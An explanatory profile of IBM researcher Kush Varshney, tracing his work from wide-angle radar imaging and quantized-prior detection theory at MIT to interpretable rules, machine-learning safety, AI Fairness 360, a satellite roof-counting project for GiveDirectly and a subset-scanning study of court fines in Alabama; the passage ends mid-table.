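# Kush Varshney: from signal processing at MIT to trustworthy AI research at IBM

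## Who is Kush Varshney, and what did he study before joining IBM?

Kush R. Varshney (born 1982 in Syracuse, New York) is an electrical engineer and machine learning researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He works on trustworthy machine learning, which studies the qualities besides accuracy that a model needs to deserve trust, such as fairness, robustness and interpretability. He and his colleagues created AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in models' decisions, and he wrote the book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022). As of June 2026, IBM Research listed him as an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical distinction, and as director of its research on human-centered trustworthy AI. He trained in signal processing, the branch of electrical engineering concerned with extracting information from noisy measurements.

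The dates below come from the curriculum vitae that Varshney (2026) keeps on his website, in its version of May 2026.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2004 | B.S., electrical and computer engineering, Cornell University |
| 2006 | S.M., electrical engineering and computer science, MIT |
| 2010 | Ph.D., electrical engineering and computer science, MIT |
| April 2010 | Postdoctoral researcher, IBM Research |
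| November 2010 | Research staff member |
| December 2016 | Research staff member and manager |
| March 2018 | Principal research staff member and manager |
| August–November 2019 | Visitor at IBM Research – Africa, Nairobi |
| April 2020 | Distinguished research staff member and manager |
| July 2023 | Distinguished research scientist and senior manager |
| April 2024 | IBM Fellow |

### Cornell and the radar work at MIT

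At Cornell, Varshney wrote an honours project under Sheila Hemami called "Greedy Postprocessing for Spatial Error Concealment in MPEG Video". MPEG is a family of standards for compressing video. When part of a compressed stream is lost in transmission, it leaves a gap in the picture, which spatial concealment fills from the surrounding parts of the same frame. A greedy algorithm takes whatever looks best at each step without planning ahead. Like the problem he took up next, this one involved recovering something nobody had observed directly, using incomplete data and an assumption about what such things usually look like.

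He went straight on to MIT, drawn to the more mathematical side of electrical engineering, as he later told the podcast Humans of AI in *Pioneering AI Fairness and Decolonial Perspectives with Kush Varshney*. From October 2004 he was a research assistant in the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, where he worked in Alan Willsky's Stochastic Systems Group. "Stochastic" means random, and the work Willsky supervised or co-wrote in those years shares an approach, which is to model, probabilistically or physically, how some noisy data came about and then work backwards from the data to the cause. Applications included radar images and sensor networks.

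Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from a moving aircraft. The radar sends out pulses along its flight path, and a computer combines the echoes as if one long antenna had received them all. A longer path covers each spot from a wider range of angles, which in principle gives finer detail. But standard processing treats every object as if it reflects equally in all directions. This is roughly true over a narrow range of angles but badly wrong over a wide one. A flat metal panel, for example, flashes when the radar faces it and nearly disappears from other angles. Averaging over all the angles gets the panel's brightness wrong and loses how it changes with angle, which is a useful clue to what the object is.

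Kim (2001) had approached the problem in a doctoral thesis under Willsky, *Exploring scatterer anisotrophy in synthetic aperture radar via sub-aperture analysis*, by dividing the flight path into shorter pieces. Comparing the images from these pieces shows when an object flashes, but each image is coarser than one from the full path, and the pieces' fixed lengths may not match the flash. Varshney used the whole path at once in his 2006 master's thesis, *Joint anisotropy characterization and image formation in wide-angle synthetic aperture radar*, which Müjdat Çetin supervised.

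*Joint Image Formation and Anisotropy Characterization in Wide-Angle SAR*, a conference paper by Varshney, Çetin and colleagues from the same year, models the reflection from each spot on the ground as a combination of simple pulses. Each pulse is "on" over one unbroken stretch of angles and "off" elsewhere. The model includes a pulse of every possible width at every possible starting angle, so N measured angles give N(N+1)/2 pulses. Seven angles need 28, and the 400 angles in one of their experiments need 80,200. The radar data r are then a weighted sum of all the pulses at all the spots, r = Φa, where Φ holds the pulses and a holds the unknown weights.

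There are more weights than measurements, so infinitely many answers fit the data. To choose among them the method minimises

‖r − Φa‖² + α‖a‖ₖᵏ, with k < 1.

The first term grows when the answer fits the data poorly, the second grows when the answer uses many pulses, and α sets the balance between them. "Sparse representation" refers to this preference for few non-zero weights, which is reasonable here because one or two pulses are usually enough to describe a real reflector. The size of the non-zero weight gives the brightness of the spot, and the width and position of its pulse give the angles from which the spot is visible, so a single calculation yields both the image and the angle dependence.

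It needs a lot of memory because the number of pulses grows with the square of the number of angles, so Varshney and colleagues also devised a greedy search. The search arranges the pulses in a triangle with the widest at the top, solves the problem for a small patch of the triangle, and uses the solution to decide where to move the patch. They tested their methods on synthetic scenes and on a public dataset of a backhoe loader. The master's thesis also covers reflecting points that seem to shift as the radar moves past, which is the subject of *Wide-Angle SAR Image Formation with Migratory Scattering Centers* (Varshney, Çetin and colleagues, 2006).

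Varshney told the IEEE Signal Processing Society in *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021) that signal processing had taught him "model-based thinking". The radar work is a fair example of this.

### A frugal doctorate

For his doctorate, Varshney moved from images to decisions. In his thesis, *Frugal hypothesis testing and classification* (2010), he studied how to limit the complexity of a decision rule, either to save resources or because a simpler rule, learned from noisy examples, often does better on new cases. Willsky was his adviser. The committee also included Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human cognition, and part of the thesis is about human decision makers.

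One chapter of the work became a journal paper, Varshney and Willsky (2010), in *Classification Using Geometric Level Sets*. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, and its decision boundary is the line, or in higher dimensions the surface, where the verdict changes. A boundary that twists enough can get every training example right and still do badly afterwards. The usual remedies penalise complexity in some indirect way. Varshney and Willsky penalise the length or surface area of the boundary itself, by minimising

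Σ L(yᵢφ(xᵢ)) + λ∮ds.

Here L is a penalty for putting example xᵢ, with label yᵢ, on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, ∮ds is the boundary's surface area, and λ sets how heavily that area counts in the total. The function φ gives each point's distance from the boundary, negative on one side and positive on the other, so the boundary is wherever φ equals zero. Mathematicians call this a level set representation, and it was already common in fluid mechanics and image processing. Training starts with a rough boundary and gradually moves it in whichever direction reduces the total. Pieces of the boundary can merge or split without special handling, because the computer only updates φ.

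In two synthetic tests with 1,000 points each, the method recovered an elliptical boundary and a strip-shaped one. It also needs fewer functions to handle many classes. Eight classes need three such functions (log₂ 8), where the standard construction needs eight. Level set methods normally store φ on a grid, which becomes cumbersome with more than three input variables, so Varshney and Willsky approximated φ by a sum of smooth bumps. They describe the results on benchmark data as competitive with well-established classifiers. The method's lasting novelty is the geometric penalty more than any gain in accuracy.

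Another part of the thesis compresses many input variables into a few while training the classifier, and extends this method to networks of sensors. The remaining part, on prior probabilities, began two years earlier as a paper with Varshney's twin brother Lav, who was also at MIT.

### Detection theory with a rounded prior

Detection theory, also called hypothesis testing, is the mathematics of deciding from noisy data which of several possible states of the world is the true one. A radar operator asks whether a blip is an aircraft; a doctor asks whether a blood test means disease. With two states, h₀ and h₁, a good decision draws on the observation y, on the prior probability p₀ (how likely h₀ was before anyone looked at the data) and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. The best rule compares how well each state explains the observation, and chooses h₁ when

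f(y | h₁) / f(y | h₀) ≥ p₀c₁₀ / ((1 − p₀)c₀₁).

The left side is the likelihood ratio. On the right, c₁₀ is the cost of a false alarm (choosing h₁ when h₀ is true) and c₀₁ is the cost of a miss. The more likely h₀ was to begin with, the stronger the evidence has to be for the rule to choose h₁. No other rule has a lower Bayes risk, which is the average cost of the errors, weighted by how likely each state is.

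Suppose a signal has mean 0 in state h₀ and mean 1 in state h₁, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The rule then chooses h₁ when y is above 0.5 + ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)). If the true prior of h₀ is 0.8, this threshold is 0.5 + ln 4 = 1.886. False alarms happen in about 3% of h₀ cases and misses in about 81% of h₁ cases, so the overall error is about 0.8 × 0.030 + 0.2 × 0.812 = 0.186.

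If a decision maker rounds the prior to 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.5 and both kinds of mistake happen about 31% of the time, for an overall error of 0.309. This is worse than ignoring the signal and always answering h₀, which would be wrong only 20% of the time.

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) uses the example of a referee who judges fouls to explain why someone would round a prior probability. Players foul at different rates, and a referee who knew each player's rate would judge better. But people can keep only a handful of categories in mind (the paper uses the psychologists' figure of seven, plus or minus two), so the referee sorts players into a few levels of dirtiness and treats everyone in a level alike. Engineers call this kind of rounding "quantization."

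The paper's contribution is a way to choose the best categories. Plotted against p₀, the Bayes risk of a decision maker with the correct prior is an arch that falls to zero at p₀ = 0 and p₀ = 1. The risk of someone who designs the rule for another prior, a, is a straight line that touches the arch at a and lies above it everywhere else. The brothers call the gap between the line and the arch the Bayes risk error. In the example above, it is about 0.12. They then look for the K categories that make the average gap smallest by alternating two steps. First they hold the representative priors fixed and put each boundary between categories where two neighbouring lines cross. Then they hold the boundaries fixed and recompute the representatives. For Gaussian signals like this one, the best representative is the average prior within the category.

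If all priors between 0 and 1 are equally common, a single category is represented by 0.5, which is the careless rounding above. Two categories are represented by 0.25 and 0.75. A true prior of 0.8 is then rounded to 0.75, which gives a threshold of 1.599 and an error of 0.189. Perfect knowledge gives an error of 0.186, so almost all of the loss is gone. With many categories, the average loss shrinks roughly as 1/K².

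The brothers later relaxed the assumption that the decision maker knows how priors are distributed within a category. In their *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013), the decision maker knows only which group a prior belongs to and guards against the worst case in that group.

### From rounded priors to discrimination

The 2008 paper ends with an application that is unusual for a signal processing journal. Suppose a referee has a limited number of categories for players, keeps separate ones for white and black players, and has met more people of his or her own race because social life is segregated. If fouling rates have exactly the same distribution in both groups, the referee minimises average error by using more of the categories for the group met more often. The economists Fryer and Jackson had already suggested this, and Varshney and Varshney derive it from their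 error measure.

In the worked example, a white referee has three categories, two for white players and one for black players, and h₀ means "no foul". The referee treats a white player whose true prior is 0.8 as a 0.75 and errs 19% of the time. For a black player with the same true prior, the referee uses 0.5 and errs 31% of the time. The referee wrongly calls a foul on about 5% of the white player's clean plays and 31% of the black player's. The two players differ only in their group, and the referee bears no ill will.

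More errors don't necessarily mean more fouls called, because the same coarse rounding helps black players with a low prior of innocence. When the referee considers the two mistakes equally bad and all priors are equally common, the effects cancel. The brothers find that a white referee calls more fouls on black players only if the referee considers missing a foul worse than calling one wrongly, and considerably worse if most plays are clean. If the referee instead considered a wrongly called foul worse, the referee would call more fouls on white players.

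The brothers devoted *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination* (2017) entirely to this application, publishing it in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* with Lav as first author. Discriminatory arrests appear to violate expected utility theory, under which a rational officer should maximise the expected value of the outcome. The usual explanations are that the officer has a taste for discrimination or that the racial groups really differ. The quantized-prior model requires neither assumption, because it keeps the utility-maximising rule and limits only its precision. Earlier, *Categorical decision making by people committees and crowds* (2011) had reviewed the theory and extended it to groups that decide by majority vote.

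The model shows that discrimination can arise without malice or group differences, so unequal treatment alone isn't enough to infer ill will. It does not establish that actual referees and police officers discriminate for the reason it describes. The best evidence in the 2008 paper comes from laboratory studies of face recognition, where the experimenters know the right answers and find that people make more errors of both kinds with faces of another race. But noisier perception of those faces would produce the same pattern, and the model assumes equal noise.

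The field evidence is weaker. Varshney and Varshney cite studies of arrests, vehicle searches, hiring and basketball fouls in which decision makers treated people of another race more harshly. They acknowledge that nobody knows the ground truth in these cases, so a higher rate of foul calls might reflect more false alarms or fewer misses. They still conclude that the findings suggest referees, police officers and personnel managers follow a "better safe than sorry" principle. To reach this conclusion, they assume the model is right and infer how much weight decision makers would have to give each kind of error for it to fit. No one measured those weights or the decision makers' mental categories, and a taste for discrimination could produce the same statistics.

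The mathematics also does not fully support their remark that discrimination appears to be a "permanent artifact" of limited human capacity. The gap in the model comes from unequal contact, so a referee who met both groups equally often would have no reason to use finer categories for one than for the other.

### Livermore, and the choice of an industrial laboratory

Varshney interned at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research laboratory in California, from May to August 2009, the last summer of the doctorate. According to Varshney's CV, the internship was in the Systems and Decision Sciences Section of the National Security Engineering Division.

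Varshney is the son and grandson of electrical engineering professors. He told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that this background was a privilege that had spared him most obstacles. He looked at industrial laboratories instead of becoming a professor because, as he explained in the Humans of AI interview more than a decade later, he liked research but was less keen on some other parts of a professor's job. Deep learning had not yet made machine learning a commercial priority, and IBM was one of the few companies with a strong research group in the field. The group he joined there, under Aleksandra Mojsilović, was using machine learning to make predictions about people, such as a company's employees, an application he said he had not thought of before.

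## How did business analytics at IBM lead to work on safe and fair machine learning?

Varshney spent his first years at IBM on forecasts of this kind, known as predictive analytics. In 2012 he and colleagues in Mojsilović's group published a paper on predicting which employees would resign, so that the company could try to keep them. Other papers estimated salespeople's productivity. He also worked for WellPoint, a US health insurer, on analytics for health insurance exchanges, the marketplaces where people buy their own cover.

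In a 2015 paper on health-insurance risk, Varshney, Dennis Wei and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy dealt with two problems common in data about people. One is privacy, which k-anonymity protects by coarsening the records until each matches at least k − 1 others. The other is covariate shift, which occurs when people train a model on one population and apply it to another. Covariate shift came up again when Varshney started to write about safety.

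### Guessing what employees know

IBM sorts its employees by job role and skill, and keeping those records accurate takes a lot of work. Varshney, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting and Recommending Skills in the Social Enterprise*, treated the task as matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table. Here the table has a row for each employee and a column for each skill, and most of its cells are empty. Employees with similar known ratings probably have similar missing ratings too, and other company data can improve the predictions. Fang, Varshney and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying and Recommending Expertise When New Skills Emerge*, compared several such methods on real corporate data, which they described as messy, subjective and incomplete.

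IBM deployed one of these systems, which Varshney and five colleagues described in *Predicting Employee Expertise for Talent Management in the Enterprise* (2014) at KDD, a data-mining conference. They used data from company systems and social media that had not been collected to judge expertise. The team trained classifiers to predict each person's job role and specialty, tried many models and sets of input variables, and chose one combination to deploy. By the time of the talk, IBM was using it for several key groups of employees and extending it to the rest of the company. The team reported that the system greatly reduced manual effort and kept records up to date.

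Those are benefits to the employer. An employee whose role the system guessed wrongly might miss an assignment and never find out why.

Varshney told Humans of AI that the group began to shift towards fairness, explainability and robustness during these projects, because it saw how much predictions about people can affect their lives. He was looking back about a decade later, and the dates fit only roughly. His first paper on interpretable rules appeared in 2013, when the workforce projects were well under way, and he had written about discrimination by referees in 2008, before he joined IBM.

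In the personal essay *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher*, Varshney (2018) says that he became an "AI researcher" at the end of 2017 because of a reorganisation and because "AI" had come to include machine learning. The content of his research had not changed, although IBM now encouraged publishable research more than industrial solutions. To show how fast the meaning of "AI" had changed, he counted the papers with "neural" in the title at AAAI, a long-established AI conference, and found none in 2013, 29 in 2017 and 92 in 2018.

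### Rules short enough to read

In *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* (2015), Su, Wei and colleagues, including Varshney, argue that accuracy alone is not enough for people to trust a model. For example, a doctor who gets a risk prediction from a computer needs the reasons for it, both to check them against medical knowledge and to explain them to the patient.

Malioutov and Varshney (2013), in *Exact Rule Learning via Boolean Compressed Sensing*, had proposed a model that a person can read directly. It is a short list of yes/no features joined by OR, so it predicts "yes" if at least one of them is present. Choosing the features is difficult, and for this they borrowed a method from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes blood samples from several people and tests the mixture. The test is positive if anyone in the mix is infected, and the laboratory can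 work out who is infected from the results of many overlapping mixtures. In rule learning, each training example corresponds to a mixture and its label to the test result. The features present in the example correspond to the people in the mix, and the features that belong in the rule correspond to the infected people.

The method minimises

Σ ξᵢ + θ Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is 1 if feature j is in the rule and 0 if not. The penalty ξᵢ counts mistakes. For an example labelled "yes", it is 1 if the rule misses it and 0 otherwise. For an example labelled "no", it is the number of features in the rule that the example has, since each of them would set off a false alarm. θ is the price of one more feature. Here is an invented case with four patients.

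| Patient | Smokes | High blood pressure | High cholesterol | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

With θ = 0.1, the rule "smokes OR high blood pressure" makes no mistakes and has a penalty of 0.2. "High blood pressure" alone misses patient 1 and has a penalty of 1.1. "High blood pressure OR high cholesterol" finds both sick patients but also flags patient 3, and has a penalty of 1.2.

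Three features allow only eight rules, so a computer can try them all, but 100 features allow about 10³⁰. Malioutov and Varshney therefore let each wⱼ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly, but the answer may include 0.4 of a feature, which means nothing in a rule. However, they proved that the linear program finds the exact rule when the data meet certain conditions. The proof parallels results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero parts from few measurements, so it is close to Varshney's radar work.

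The same program can learn rules joined by AND, because "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A, or not B". Combining the two gives more expressive rules. Su and colleagues quote one from earlier work for a 45-year-old man, whose ten-year risk of coronary heart disease is below 5% if

- he does not smoke, OR
- his total cholesterol is below 160 AND his systolic blood pressure is below 140.

In 2013 Malioutov and Varshney built such rules one clause at a time, removing the examples that each clause had dealt with. This method is greedy, so a poor first clause stays in the rule. Su and colleagues instead go back and revise each clause in light of the others, and they found noticeably lower error rates than with single-clause rules. Varshney's IBM colleagues Dash, Gunluk and Wei continued this work in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018), which efficiently searches a vast number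 of possible clauses and calculates a limit on how far the result can be from the best possible rule.

### Safety as an engineer defines it

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explained what a readable rule protects people from, using a definition of safety from the general literature on engineering safety. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a lack of knowledge leaves the probabilities wholly or partly unknown. Making a system safe means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), which the journal *Big Data* published in 2017, extended the argument to robots, vehicles and other physical systems.

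Machine learning normally minimises the average error on the training data,

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is the model, m is the number of examples and L is the penalty for predicting h(xᵢ) when the truth is yᵢ. This deals with risk, provided the training data resemble the cases the model will meet. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 10,000 adults and the model gets 1% of them wrong. The average error is 0.01. If the hospital then uses the model on children, the average is still 0.01 whether the model is right about every child or wrong about every child, because the sum has no term for children. More adults would not help.

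Varshney points out that the problem can arise even when the training data come from the right population. Some combinations of features are so rare that the training set has no examples of them, and for those the prediction depends entirely on the assumptions built into the model. He also counts the small number of cases in actual use as a source of uncertainty. A model with a 5% error rate has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten patients, which would be at least double its average rate. This third source fits the definition less well than the others, because anyone who knows the 5% can calculate the 40%, which makes it closer to what Varshney calls risk. His last objection is that L measures how far a prediction is from the truth, not how much the mistake hurts someone.

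He divides applications into two classes. "Type A" covers consequential decisions such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where data are often unrepresentative and few predictions are made. "Type B" covers low-stakes decisions made in huge numbers, such as how much to compress a video or which news story to put at the top of a web page. He argues that minimising average error is enough for Type B. The news example has aged badly, because he judges each outcome separately against the threshold for harm, and a ranking system that slightly harms each of a hundred million readers would never cross it. Varshney and Alemzadeh dropped the two labels but still treated such products as low-stakes, writing that their bad outcomes "may only hypothetically lead to human consequences".

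For Type A, Varshney takes four strategies from engineering and looks for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

| Strategy | Example from engineering | Example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model people can read, without features that have no causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A beam stronger than its expected load | Training for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average |
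| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Software that warns users about mistakes in setup; open code and data |

Short rules belong under inherently safe design because a person can see a quirk of the training data in the rule and remove it. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining a complex model after the fact does not count, since the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

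Models using the "safe fail" strategy usually decline to answer when a case lies close to the decision boundary, where they are assumed to be least sure. But in a region with no training data, the boundary's position is nearly arbitrary, so even a prediction far from it can be a complete guess. Varshney proposes sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person. Human review takes time, and Varshney and Alemzadeh concede that a system working in milliseconds can only stop itself, as a dead man's switch stops a train.

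### Can anyone minimise an uncertainty they haven't noticed?

Taken literally, the definition asks for something impossible. To minimise a quantity, an engineer has to measure it or at least put a bound on it. The mathematics of safety reserves shows the problem well. The engineer writes θ for whatever is unknown, and picks the model h that makes

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

as small as possible, where R is the model's risk and R* is the lowest risk any model could have achieved had θ been known. This guards against the worst θ on the list. If nobody thought to put children on the list, the model is no safer for them. Sending rare cases to a person covers more ground, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong. But it works only if the case looks rare in the recorded features. A patient with an unrecorded condition looks ordinary.

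Varshney and Alemzadeh partly allow for this. They say an explicit objective, constraints, or people and procedures outside the algorithm may reduce the uncertainty. On that reading, "minimise" means "work to reduce", and no calculation can confirm that a system has become safe. They also note that some decision theorists think all uncertainty can be expressed as probability. If those theorists are right, the two halves of the definition are the same. The practical advice would still apply, because an engineer who assigned a probability to "something I haven't thought of" would still want readable models and human review.

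### From a safety factor to AI Fairness 360

In the 2016 paper, Varshney treated fairness as a kind of safety reserve, in which the risk of harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, should not be much greater than the risk to everyone else. He first wrote this as a minimum of 4/5 on the ratio of the two harms, which was a mistake because it sets no upper limit on the harm to the protected group. In the later paper, he and Alemzadeh corrected it to a maximum of 5/4. Their formula needs another correction because it adds up the harm to each group without dividing by the group's size, so a model could pass however badly it treated the members of a small minority.

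The following year, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), by Flavio Calmon, Wei, Varshney and two other colleagues, introduced an algorithm that changes data before a model is trained on them. The method edits records at random, with probabilities chosen to keep the edited data as close as possible to the original under two limits. The rate of favourable outcomes may differ only slightly between groups of people, and no individual's record may change too much. Without the second limit, the smallest overall change that equalises the groups might involve altering a few people's records beyond recognition.

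AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, combined this and other methods in one Python package. Varshney told Humans of AI that it was the team's first open-source toolkit and was meant to become part of working data scientists' usual routine. The paper describing it has 18 authors.

The toolkit's algorithms intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, as in the 2017 method. In-processing changes how the model is trained, for instance by adding an unfairness penalty to the average error. Post-processing changes only the model's outputs, which is the only option for someone who bought the model and can't retrain it.

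One of the toolkit's metrics is the disparate impact ratio, the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group. If a bank approves 48 of 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group and 60 of 100 from the other, the ratio is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8, which just meets the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from US employment practice. If every rejection is equally harmful, Varshney and Alemzadeh's harm ratio compares the rejection rates instead, giving 0.52/0.40 = 1.3, which is over their limit of 5/4. The same decisions pass one test and fail the other, although both tests are based on the four-fifths rule. Neither takes account of who would have repaid the loan, and metrics that do can give a third answer. A toolkit can calculate all of these, but somebody has to decide which one matters in each case.

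Researchers outside IBM have studied how well practitioners cope with such choices. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compares six toolkits and draws on a focus group, interviews and a survey to identify gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while using the toolkits. They concluded that toolkits should do more to help users fit the analysis to their own setting and discuss it with colleagues. Varshney's group also worked on usability, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper, led by Brianna Richardson, on a "practitioner-friendly" method that reduces bias by adding, removing or relabelling training examples. The method makes bias easier to reduce, but practitioners still have to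 choose a metric.

The team also moved its methods into IBM's commercial software. Varshney told Humans of AI that the team had produced the first bias-mitigation algorithm in an "enterprise-grade commercial product", but he did not name the product or the algorithm.

The same group later produced other tools. AI Explainability 360 collects methods for explaining data and models to different audiences. Uncertainty Quantification 360 helps developers estimate how much to trust each of a model's predictions. FactSheets are documents in which the supplier of an AI service declares how it built and tested the service, much as manufacturers declare that a product conforms to a standard.

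## What did the social-good projects and the stay in Nairobi add?

In August 2013, while much of his IBM work still concerned employees and sales teams, Varshney began volunteering for DataKind, a New York organisation that connects data scientists with nonprofits. He and another volunteer, Brian Abelson, helped a charity look for poor villages in satellite images. Their published paper and DataKind's later account differ on how well this worked.

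### Counting roofs from above

The charity, GiveDirectly, sends money to extremely poor households by mobile phone and lets them spend it as they like. In Kenya and Uganda it looked for villages with many thatched roofs, because families who could afford a metal roof usually bought one. One staff member could survey about five villages a day. In *Targeting Direct Cash Transfers to the Extremely Poor* (2014), Abelson, Varshney and Sun tried to replace the survey with free images from Google Maps.

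Ten DataKind volunteers spent a weekend clicking on the roofs in 1,468 images and marking each as thatched or metal. They marked 8,536 roofs, 70% of them thatched. To find roofs in new images, the software slides a small white square across the picture and scores how well each spot matches it. With a strict threshold, only the bright metal roofs match. As the threshold loosens, thatched roofs appear too, and then things that aren't roofs at all. The counts at 14 thresholds, along with the colours in the image, go into a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. It estimates the number of roofs in image i, nᵢ, and the share of them that are metal, mᵢ. The metal share for a village is then

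Σ nᵢmᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

so an image full of fields or cloud counts for almost nothing.

In cross-validation, the software classified 89.67% of individual roofs correctly, compared with 70.28% for always answering "thatched". It did less well at estimating the share of metal roofs in an image, which was the quantity GiveDirectly needed. Those estimates were off by 0.162 on average, compared with 0.212 for giving every image the overall average. Abelson and colleagues expected the errors to shrink when they averaged many images of a village, but they had no true village figures to check this. The top twelve villages on their list had estimated metal shares between 0.190 and 0.230, too close together to rank reliably.

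GiveDirectly piloted the system in early 2014 to pick about 50 villages in western Kenya for a $4 million campaign. The paper estimates that surveying all 507 candidate villages by hand would have taken 101 person-days and about $4,000 in wages.

DataKind's *Using Satellite Imagery to Find Villages In Need*, however, reports that accuracy in the field was only about 22% (DataKind does not explain what the figure measures) and that GiveDirectly decided not to adopt the algorithm. Some images were poor, and the village boundaries the team had traced from PDF maps were slightly off. Many thatched buildings were kitchens and sheds, and averaging doesn't remove that kind of error. If 50 families each have a metal-roofed house and a thatched kitchen, the system classifies the village as half thatched, although nobody lives under thatch. Abelson and colleagues had noticed this problem and left it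 for future campaigns.

GiveDirectly went back to census data and door-to-door visits. It also had to give up the roof criterion when it moved to a new county, Homa Bay, where even a perfect roof classifier would have been useless. According to GiveDirectly's *How do we tell who is poor*, fewer than 3% of households there had thatched roofs, compared with around 40% in the county where it had worked before.

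Another weakness of the criterion was that people changed their behavior in response to it. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact of Anti-Poverty Programs* (2021), which evaluates transfers in 653 Kenyan villages, explains that the thatch rule prompted recipients to spend the money on better roofs, so roofs improved more than wealth did. The paper therefore measures the ground area of buildings and ignores roof material. GiveDirectly had been testing a broader approach since 2013, partly to reduce gaming. Its *What happened when we gave to whole villages* describes paying nearly everyone in 19 villages and only households with thatched roofs in 18 others. The broader approach raised the share of eligible households from five in ten to nine in ten.

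### A social-good programme inside IBM

Volunteering led Varshney and Mojsilović to start their own programme, IBM Science for Social Good, which Varshney co-directed from 2015 to 2023. Many projects brought together IBM researchers, a summer student, and an outside organisation or expert who knew the problem. In 2016, for example, Subhabrata Majumdar, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, worked with IBM researchers and the ecologist Barbara Han on predicting which primates might carry the Zika virus. The next year Jonathan Galsurkar, a master's student at Columbia, worked on software that searches national development plans for passages relevant to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover issues such as hunger and poverty.

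Varshney told the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2021 that the programme had run over 35 projects, and two years later he told Humans of AI it was probably close to 40. Both are counts of projects undertaken, which can differ from the number of partners who went on using the results, as the roof project shows.

In their 2019 workshop paper *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Varshney and Mojsilović argued that the field had to move beyond one-off demonstrations. The paper accepts that these had proved such partnerships possible, but holds that real impact requires shared, open platforms for needs that many organisations have in common, such as analysing development reports. In the roof project, for example, a later DataKind volunteer, Lluis Canet, thought that newer techniques might make the algorithm usable, but only with significant further effort. That effort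 was hard to justify for a single charity that had other ways to find villages.

ChatGPT could soon do part of this job. Around 2018, Varshney's team had spent a couple of months building software for a human-rights group, the International Center for Advocates Against Discrimination, to label sentences in its documents by Sustainable Development Goal. In January 2023, he told Humans of AI, he sat beside one of the group's staff while she did the same task with ChatGPT in five minutes. He concluded that many analyses would no longer need a data scientist, though he gave no measured comparison of the two sets of labels. The lesson also doesn't apply to every project. The roof algorithm passed its tests on labelled images but failed when people checked it in the villages, and that kind of check would still require visits.

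### Nairobi and a method for finding unusual groups

Varshney spent August to November 2019 at IBM Research – Africa in Nairobi. He later said the stay gave him "a different vantage point on the work". His collaborators at the laboratory included Skyler Speakman, a specialist in multidimensional subset scanning, which finds groups of people whose outcomes differ from everyone else's. Varshney credits his colleagues in Africa with teaching him the method but does not say when. He and Speakman had already published together in January 2019, before the visit.

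Its best-known use in his work is in Alabama. In 2021 judges in Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, agreed to take part in a study of the fines, court fees and restitution that people owe after a conviction. IBM researchers worked with the advocacy group Alabama Appleseed and the Center for Justice Innovation. Lara Yejas, Joshi and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Racial and Neighborhood Disparities in Legal Financial Obligations in Jefferson County, Alabama*. The data covered about 27,000 cases from 2014 to 2019, of which about 13,000 were complete.

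Subset scanning searches for the group to compare, whereas an ordinary analysis starts with one, such as Black defendants, and compares its fines with other people's. Here it used seven features: the person's race, gender and age band, and the neighbourhood's income, racial majority and two education levels. Six of these have two values, and a group can include either value or both, which makes three choices for each. Age has three bands, which can be combined in seven ways, so there are 3⁶ × 7 = 5,103 possible groups.

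The search gives each group a score, which for the Berk-Jones statistic used here is essentially

N [q ln(q/α) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))],

where N is the size of the group, q is the share of its members who owe more than some threshold, and α is the share expected from the population as a whole. Suppose α is 10%. A group of 80 people with q = 21% scores 4.2, while a group of five with q = 40% scores only 1.6, so a moderate excess in a large group beats a striking one in a handful of people. The algorithm improves the group one feature at a time and stops when no single change raises the score. This may miss the best group of all. A computer could simply check 5,103 groups, but each added feature multiplies the number.

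Lara Yejas and colleagues ran the search separately for each of the 30 most common charges, because fines depend on the offence.

| Charge | People | Group found | Threshold | Reported disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana possession, 1st degree | 194 | Middle-aged Black men | $2,337 | 9.8 times as likely to exceed it |
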